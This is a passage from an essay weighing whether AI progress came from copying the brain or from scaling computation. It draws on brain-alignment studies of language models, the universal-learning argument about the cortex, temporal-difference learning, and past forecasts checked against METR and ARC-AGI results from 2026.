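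Before 2017 the leading language programs were recurrent networks, which read one word at a time and carry an internal state forward. They have loops, as the cortex does, but progress in language sped up when engineers replaced them with transformers, which are less brain-like. The change may not be permanent, since *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* also notes renewed interest in recurrent designs, partly because transformers use so much energy. But even the newer recurrent designs often have no close counterpart in neural circuits.

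Engineers could not have copied a language circuit. Physicians have known since the nineteenth century that damage to certain areas of the brain, such as Broca's area, impairs speech. That shows where the brain does some of its language processing, but not how. Hubel and Wiesel could put electrodes into the visual cortex of cats, but no laboratory animal has human language. Researchers can only rarely record from single neurons in people, usually during treatment for conditions such as epilepsy. Functional MRI, the usual alternative, is too coarse to show a circuit.

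The fourth premise is therefore half right about language. Language had no understood template, but engineers did not have to wait for one. A defender of copying could reply that a transformer is still a network of simple units with adjustable connections, an idea that goes back to a 1943 model of neurons. That is true, and transformers do owe this idea to neuroscience. But if an idea this general counts as a template, engineers had one for every ability before the first convolutional network existed, and would not have had to wait for any of them.

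### Language models and brain recordings

Researchers have since found many similarities between language models and the brain, usually by applying the regression described earlier to sentences instead of images.

*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 studies comparing language models with the brain and concludes that larger and more capable models tend to match the brain better. *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain* (2023) reports a correlation of 0.95 between this match and the logarithm of the number of weights. If the match keeps improving with size, scaling might be making models more brain-like without anyone copying the brain.

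The growth may come partly from the regression, because larger models describe each word with more numbers and each number is another predictor. *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data* (Lin, Zhu and Schuler, 2025) tested this on three sets of reading times and two sets of functional MRI recordings. For one of the MRI sets, a regression had about 308 sentences per person to learn from, but up to 5,120 predictors from the largest model in the main comparison.

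They first repeated the usual analysis with 25 trained models, and larger ones predicted the human data better in three of the five sets. They then took another family of models, called Pythia, and compared each model before and after training. The two versions have equally many predictors, so the difference between their correlations with the human data,

$$\Delta=r_{\text{trained}}-r_{\text{untrained}},$$

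shows how much the training contributes. Untrained models also improved with size in most of the data sets, although they knew nothing about language. The contribution of training, $\Delta$, shrank as models grew. The decline was statistically significant in 14 of 20 comparisons, and the other six pointed the same way. In three data sets $\Delta$ fell to about zero in models with a few billion weights.

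Lin and colleagues suggest that language models and human sentence processing may differ substantially, and differ more as models grow. Their result doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because a trained and an untrained model could predict equally well for different reasons, and a difference of zero in their scores would then hide a real difference between them. In a separate 2025 study, Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues controlled for size by picking the same number of units from every model, and found that the match with the brain neither rose nor fell as models grew. *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain* also cites earlier evidence that large untrained models match the brain poorly. It seems safe to conclude that the match is real, at least in smaller models, and that its growth with size is in doubt. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*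 (2026) notes that dimensionality may partly explain such results in vision as well.

In *Alignment between Brains and AI*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared patterns of similarity directly, without regression, for 36 language models and 594 vision models. More capable models were more brain-like, with a correlation of 0.89 for language and 0.53 for vision. But the recordings came from people looking at photographs, while the language models processed captions of those photographs, so the result concerns the content of scenes more than the processing of language. Shen and colleagues also found that the resemblance appeared before good performance during training, and suggested that it might be a necessary step, though the order alone doesn't establish that. They interpret the pattern as convergent evolution, as in the earlier example of eyes.

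*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) comes closer than any correlation to testing whether a model's resemblance to the brain affects its language ability. It describes versions of GPT-2, an early language model, that were altered to predict brain activity less well than control versions. The altered models also became worse at language. This doesn't show that the ability came from the brain, however, because activity in a reader's brain reflects the grammar and meaning of the text, and a model that represented these less accurately would get worse at both tasks.

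*Brain-AI convergence*, a paper from June 2026, lists broader parallels, such as learning from prediction errors. These may turn out to be deep, but researchers noticed them after the transformer had succeeded, so its design could not have been based on them.

### One learning procedure for the whole cortex?

The strongest argument for combining the copying and scaling explanations starts from the anatomy of the cortex. In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle pointed out that the areas for sight, hearing, touch and movement look alike, with the same layers and types of cell. He proposed that they all perform the same basic operation and differ mainly in what they are connected to. If he was right, an idea taken from the visual cortex might also work for speech or planning, because the operation it performs is not specific to vision.

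The best-known evidence comes from experiments published in 2000, in which Mriganka Sur and colleagues redirected nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets so that visual signals reached the auditory cortex. Cells there came to respond most strongly to lines at particular angles, as cells in V1 do, and the animals responded to the signals as light rather than sound. The rewired cortex worked less well than normal visual cortex. In some blind people, the visual cortex helps process Braille or the echoes of tongue clicks.

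In 2015 Jacob Cannell drew on this evidence to argue that the brain is a universal learning machine. He proposed that the genome supplies a learning procedure, a system of rewards, a rough layout and a small library of simple circuits, and that everything else in the adult mind is learned. He cited deep learning as indirect support, because a few simple methods running on fast chips had overtaken specialised programs in vision, speech and video games. For the same reason, he expected general AI to come from a general learning system rather than separately engineered mental abilities.

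Alex Zhu made a more cautious version of the argument in 2020. He pointed out that the ferret results could also be explained if each patch of cortex carried several built-in programs and switched on the one that suited its input, much as a stem cell becomes skin or muscle depending on its surroundings. He changed his mind because one method, training a network on large amounts of data, worked for recognising images, producing speech and judging positions in Go. Go surprised him most, since he had expected strategic intuition to need something quite different from perception. He concluded that general learning procedures exist, which made it more likely that the cortex uses one. He acknowledged that the inference depends on how closely an artificial network's intuition resembles a person's.

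Critics point to how specialised the brain is. The same functions appear in nearly the same places in different people, and damage to a particular area can remove one ability, such as recognising faces, sometimes permanently. A foal can walk and follow its mother within hours of birth, which leaves little time for learning. The rewiring experiments swapped one sense for another, and senses may have more in common with each other than with planning or grammar. Cannell replied that location explains much of the consistency between people, because an area becomes visual if visual signals reach it first. He also accepted that older parts of the brain contain inborn circuits for movement.

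These are good objections to the claim that the brain starts out almost blank. They are less effective against the weaker claim that much of the cortex learns in a similar way from different inputs, which would be enough for an idea from vision to apply to other abilities.

But even that idea would not support the fourth premise. If one procedure produces many abilities, engineers who have it don't need to wait for a separate template for language or planning. They also did not copy that procedure from the brain, since the networks learn by backpropagation and nobody yet knows what rule the cortex uses. Cannell himself thought backpropagation was biologically implausible and favoured target propagation, one of the methods that later failed on ImageNet in Bartunov and colleagues' tests.

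### Temporal-difference learning

If any learning rule in AI has a well-supported counterpart in the brain, it is temporal-difference learning, a method for learning from delayed rewards. The learner keeps an estimate $V(s)$ of how much reward will follow from each situation $s$. After moving from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ and receiving a reward $r_{t+1}$, it calculates how far the estimate was wrong and corrects it:

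$$\delta_t=r_{t+1}+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),\qquad V(s_t)\leftarrow V(s_t)+\alpha\,\delta_t$$

Here $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. Suppose a chess program estimates the value of its position at 0.5, and after the next move it estimates the new position at 0.8. With no immediate reward and $\gamma=1$, the error is 0.3, so the program raises its estimate for the earlier position without waiting for the game to end.

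In the 1990s, neuroscientists found that cells releasing the chemical dopamine behave much like $\delta_t$. They fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when an expected reward doesn't arrive. The algorithm was developed before this discovery, though people often cite the similarity as a case where AI learned from the brain.

Gershman traces the history of temporal-difference learning in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* Richard Sutton, who later wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, and Andrew Barto drew on studies of how animals learn that one event predicts another. They published a model of such learning in 1981 and another in 1990, based on largely the same experiments. Only the later model used temporal-difference learning, which Sutton had set out in 1988. Gershman argues that if the animal data had strongly inspired the algorithm,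 it would have appeared in 1981. In his account, they first had to work out exactly what problem a learner has to solve.

The animal studies deserve slightly more credit than that argument gives them, since a good idea can take years to develop from the evidence that prompted it. But those studies were about behaviour, so at most the credit belongs to psychology, not to the study of a brain circuit. Gershman suggests using neuroscience mainly as a check. If engineers invent an algorithm and neuroscientists later find signs of it in the brain, that is a reason to think the algorithm is on the right track.

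## Predictions made from each explanation, and how they turned out

If the copying explanation is right, the best forecasts of AI's progress should have come from people who followed brain research. If the scaling explanation is right, they should have come from people who followed the growth of computing. Writers on both sides made forecasts between 2015 and 2022, and those based on computing power have done better so far. But some of these missed important developments, and none was based on a precise theory of which abilities would appear when.

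### AI abilities in late 2026

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons on its tasks, largely in software, were doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

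ARC-AGI, a series of tests that François Chollet began in 2019, measures reasoning about unfamiliar problems. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. When Chollet and colleagues described the test in *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025), OpenAI's o3 scored 3 per cent. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 per cent.

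ARC-AGI-3 uses small interactive games without instructions. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve all of them and the leading models scored under 1 per cent. Eight months later, Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* reported 70.3 per cent for Astra with the standard test setup and 100 per cent with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports 79 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with the standard setup.

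### Looking to the rest of the brain

In February 2020 Sejnowski wrote that insights into autonomy and general intelligence might come from brain regions essential for planning and survival, but that "major breakthroughs will be needed". He expected builders of autonomous systems to draw inspiration from the basal ganglia, which he linked to reinforcement learning, and the cerebellum, which predicts the results of movements. He also wrote that the largest networks were reaching a billion weights, and three months later OpenAI announced GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

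The agents that METR tests descend from models like GPT-3, not from models of the basal ganglia. Engineers train them to predict text and then use reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Sejnowski could fairly count the reinforcement learning in his favour, although its best-known algorithm predates the discovery of a counterpart in dopamine cells. He also gave no date and allowed that a hybrid of brain-like networks and computer-like memory might work, so it is hard to say what would have proved him wrong.

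Tim Dettmers, a deep learning researcher, made a more specific argument in 2015. He was answering the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected computers to match the brain's computing power by about 2020 and human-level AI to follow by 2030. Kurzweil's method was roughly to multiply the number of synapses by how often neurons fire. With Dettmers's figures of 10 trillion synapses and 200 firings a second, that gives

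$$10^{13}\times 200=2\times10^{15}$$

operations a second. Dettmers thought the method left out most of the work. Experiments had shown that dendrites, the branches that collect a neuron's input, process signals themselves, and he compared a single neuron to a convolutional network with two convolutional layers. He concluded that a technological singularity, a runaway growth of machine intelligence, was unlikely this century.

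The century has 74 years left, so Dettmers's conclusion is still open. His reasoning now looks weaker, because models do a day's software work without simulating what happens inside a dendrite. He also used a firing rate about 200 times the average that Olshausen gave for cortical neurons. Although Dettmers started from the biology of neurons, he and Kurzweil both based their forecasts on computing power, and disagreed about how much of it a brain has.

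### Same or different?

Thomas Serre's group at Brown University came closest to naming a feature of the brain that machines would need. In 2018 Junkyung Kim, Matthew Ricci and Serre trained convolutional networks on 23 visual puzzles made of simple shapes. The networks learned rules about position, such as whether one curve lay inside another, but struggled to tell whether two shapes were the same. Accuracy fell as the number of possible arrangements grew. When the researchers fed each shape into the network separately, the task became easy.

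In Brown University's *Research identifies key weakness in modern computer vision systems* (2018), Serre suggested that people attend to one of two objects, hold it in working memory and then attend to the other. Smarter computer vision might therefore require networks closer to the recurrent processing of human vision. Ricci, Cadène and Serre (2020) extended the case for attention and working memory in *Same-different conceptualization*. They held machines to the standard of newborn ducklings, which can learn sameness from a single example, and bees, which can transfer it from sight to smell. They saw little hope of truly intelligent visual reasoning in machines that lack this ability.

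The original puzzles did not strictly require feedback. Kim's networks had at most six layers. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2020) tested ResNet-50, a much deeper feed-forward network pretrained on ImageNet. It reached high accuracy on all 23 puzzles with 28,000 training images, while Kim's group had used a million. With only 1,000 images, the same-different puzzles were still harder than the others. But people have a lifetime of visual experience before they try such puzzles, and nobody knows how they would do without it.

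A network that is highly accurate on familiar kinds of images still falls short of the ducklings' standard, because it might have learned sameness only for shapes like those in its training set. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues, 2023) reports that certain pretrained transformers met that standard, with almost perfect accuracy on images unlike those they had trained on.

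Ricci and colleagues had argued that a network must ignore many differences between images to recognise objects, but must keep the details and compare them to judge sameness. This argument about whether a design suits its task has held up fairly well, since attention lets a transformer compare every patch with every other. But they called this form of attention less biologically plausible than earlier forms, and wrote that systems using it were arguably "diverging again from their biological cousins". Their forecast did better where it was based on the demands of the task than where it was based on the brain, although they said they were not committed to any one mechanism.

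They also listed the original ARC among the tests of visual reasoning. Models have now nearly solved its successor, ARC-AGI-2, but they usually receive the grids as rows of numbers, so their scores are better evidence of reasoning than of vision.

### Loops without a copied circuit

The models that do well on these tests reason in many steps, each using the results of earlier ones. This might seem to confirm the claim about feedback. Ricci and Serre (2020), in *Hierarchical Models of the Visual System*, explain that a circuit with loops carries its state forward in time, so it can process one part of a scene, store the result and then process another part.

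A language model also carries a state forward in the text it has written so far, although the transformer itself is feed-forward. If the network has $L$ layers and writes $n$ words before it answers, it can run up to $nL$ layers of computation in sequence. With 100 layers and 10,000 words, that is up to a million layers, compared with 100 for a one-word answer.

Ricci and Serre were right that hard problems benefit from loops that store intermediate results. But many systems can loop this way, and engineers didn't need to study the visual cortex to discover it. An ordinary computer program does it whenever it repeats a step and saves the result. The cortex's loops run directly between neurons, whereas a language model's loop runs through the words it writes. If that resembles anything human, it resembles a person working on paper, which anyone can observe without recording from neurons.

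### Forecasts from computing power

GPT-3 was 117 times the size of GPT-2, its predecessor. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word, yet it could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its input. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern (2020) saw this as support for the strong claim that once engineers have a design that scales, such as attention or convolution, larger networks trained on more varied data will develop more sophisticated behaviour by themselves.

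Part of the argument came from a measured trend. The loss of language models fell with training computation $C$ roughly as

$$L=2.57\,C^{-0.048}$$

where $C$ is in petaflop/s-days, the work of a machine that does $10^{15}$ operations a second for a day. GPT-3 used 3,640 of these, which gives a loss of 1.73. A thousand times as much computation would lower the loss to 1.24, or by 28 per cent. Gwern admitted not knowing what abilities that would bring. The reason for expecting reasoning was a separate argument: after a model has learned spelling and grammar, many of its remaining errors involve cause and effect, such as predicting that ice cream in a freezer will melt. To keep improving, it has to learn about the world.

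Gwern asked whether GPT-3 would set off a race towards models 100 times larger, trained on text, images and video and combined with reinforcement learning on thousands of tasks, including coding. In a note added in October 2025, Gwern answered, "Roughly, yes." This self-assessment is fair. The essay was less accurate about companies than about the technology, since it also said it was unlikely that many organisations would change their approach, "much less kick off an 'arms race'".

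The essay's comparison of two companies is close to an experiment on the copying explanation. In Gwern's account, DeepMind expected to reproduce a mammalian brain module by module, inventing each part before scaling it up, which would probably take another decade or two. OpenAI bet on training simple designs at large scale. OpenAI's bet paid off first. After ChatGPT, Google Brain and DeepMind scrambled to catch up, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. (Transformer here is a news site.)

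The comparison between OpenAI and DeepMind was poorly controlled. Google researchers had invented the transformer, so OpenAI's success did not depend on its own ideas alone. Reinforcement learning, DeepMind's specialty, has become increasingly important in training language models. Gwern, an outsider, described a stricter plan than the one Hassabis and colleagues had published, which treated biological plausibility only as a guide.

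In 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo criticised the common argument that human-level AI must be far away because the brain has some property nobody knows how to build. Before the first aeroplanes, people could have made the same argument about flight by pointing to birds that stay up for hours without flapping. Comparing the power and weight of engines with those of birds would have given a better forecast. The argument from a missing property works only if the property is necessary and remains hard to build once everything else is in place. Feedback was not necessary for the same-different puzzles, and step-by-step reasoning did not remain hard to build, since it followed soon after large language models.

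Kokotajlo's argument removes a reason to expect AI that transforms the world to arrive late, but it does not imply an early date. In the discussion that followed, he and a critic each ran their own version of the same forecasting model with similar assumptions about the length of training tasks. Kokotajlo's version gave a median date of 2031, and the critic's gave 2041.

Jacob Cannell had expected in 2015 that general AI would come from a general learning system, and the rise of language models fits that well. In 2022 he added dates. He proposed that the ability of a brain or network depends mainly on the total computation it spends on learning,

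$$P=C\times T$$

where $C$ is the number of operations in each cycle and $T$ is the number of cycles. The table gives some of his estimates.

| System | Operations spent on learning |
|---|---|
| Honey bee's brain | 10¹⁷ |
| AlexNet | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Owl monkey's visual cortex | 10²¹ |
| CLIP, a vision transformer trained with text | 10²¹ |
| Raven's brain | 2 × 10²² |
| VPT, a network that plays Minecraft | 5 × 10²² |
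| GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ |
| Human brain | 10²⁵ |
| Ethereum mining | 5 × 10²⁸ |

Cannell expected AI to match people between 2026 and 2032, and put the chance of human-level general AI by 2032 at about 75 per cent. That period has just begun, so it is too early to judge the forecast, though METR's results fit it better than they fit Dettmers's forecast. Cannell's comparisons of AI with animals are loose. Cannell first wrote that VPT played Minecraft as well as human experts, but withdrew this after a critic objected and said only that it could make diamond tools.

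The last row of the table shows that computation alone is not enough. Computers mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum did 5,000 times as many operations as Cannell's estimate for a human brain and learned nothing. His rule applies only to designs that are flexible and efficient learners, so it assumes a suitable design, which is what the structure explanation is about.

### How much a correct forecast proves

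A correct forecast supports one explanation over another only if the first made the outcome more likely. For explanations $A$ and $B$ and an outcome $F$,

$$\frac{P(A\mid F)}{P(B\mid F)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(F\mid A)}{P(F\mid B)}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that rapid progress in language by 2026 had a probability of 0.8 under the scaling explanation. The probability might have been 0.6 under the structure explanation, because attention suits sentences in which related words are far apart, and 0.1 under the copying explanation, which assumes that language must wait for a template from the brain. Observing the progress then multiplies the odds of scaling against copying by 8, but the odds of scaling against structure by only 1.3. Successful forecasts from computing power are therefore good evidence that progress doesn't have to wait for neuroscience, but weak evidence that design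 doesn't matter.

Forecasts that came true are also easier to remember than those that failed. Gwern praises the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in 1998 that affordable computers would rival the human brain in the 2020s. But earlier enthusiasts for neural networks had been badly wrong. In 1958 the US Navy demonstrated the perceptron, an early learning machine, and *The New York Times* reported that the Navy expected it to lead to a computer that could walk, talk, see, write and be conscious of its existence. Both forecasts relied on the same faith in simple learning machines, which was no help in predicting when they would succeed until someone combined it with a measure of computing power.

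### Learning from fewer examples

The brain still seems to have one large advantage, which is that it needs much less data. A writer for Transformer qualified for a Florida driving licence after 50 supervised hours at the wheel. Waymo's driverless cars have covered more than 200 million miles, plus billions in simulation. If the writer averaged 30 miles an hour, she drove 1,500 miles, so Waymo's cars have driven over 130,000 times as far on real roads. But a teenager has spent years learning to see, move and predict what other people will do before the first lesson, so the size of the gap depends, as with the same-different puzzles, on whether that earlier learning is counted.

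Cannell counts everything that reaches the senses, and estimates that a person learns from about $10^{16}$ bits, a thousand times as many as Chinchilla, a language model from 2022. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), Gwern rejects that comparison because most of what the senses deliver is repetitive, and because people who are deaf or blind often have normal fluid intelligence despite receiving much less sensory data. Gwern is also unconvinced that the brain uses a better learning rule, since the biologically plausible rules proposed so far have done no better than backpropagation. In narrow comparisons, such as one between transformers and chicks raised in virtual reality, networks seem to learn from limited data about as well as animals do.

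Nobody has a good explanation for this. Gwern proposes training extremely large networks in large steps on small, varied datasets, but rates the idea "unlikely". Evolution may have given people useful assumptions about the world before birth. If so, the brain would be a good place to look for better inductive biases, and this reason for studying it is compatible with the structure explanation. The gap has not stopped models from doing long software tasks, for which examples are plentiful. It matters more for robots, whose training data are so scarce that some companies now pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry.

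### Bets on other approaches

Several well-known researchers are betting that scaling language models will not be enough. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to develop world models, which predict the consequences of actions. His design predicts a compressed description of what will happen next instead of every pixel or word. World Labs, founded by Fei-Fei Li, raised $1 billion for related work. David Silver, who led reinforcement learning at DeepMind, raised over $1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to build systems that learn from their own experience without imitating people.

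These sums show how strongly investors believe in the founders, but there are few results yet. The head of one world-model company compared current systems to GPT-2. Unreasonable Labs, which raised $13.5 million to combine language models with explicit symbols, reported that its system had proposed a strong, light and flexible sheet modelled on a butterfly's wing. Transformer's writer and editor gave the problem to an ordinary language model, Claude Opus 4.8, and it produced something similar that looked passable to them.

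The companies that run the largest models are hedging too. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind estimated a roughly 50 per cent chance that one or two big ideas are still missing, and OpenAI hired Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, to study new designs. If one of these new approaches succeeds, it will count against the view that existing designs need only more data and computing power. It would not automatically count in favour of copying the brain, because LeCun, Silver and Unreasonable Labs are not waiting for neuroscientists to finish explaining a circuit. LeCun's design is only loosely inspired by the brain, Silver is pursuing a general learning method much as Sutton recommends, and Unreasonable Labs draws on cognitive science and older symbolic AI.
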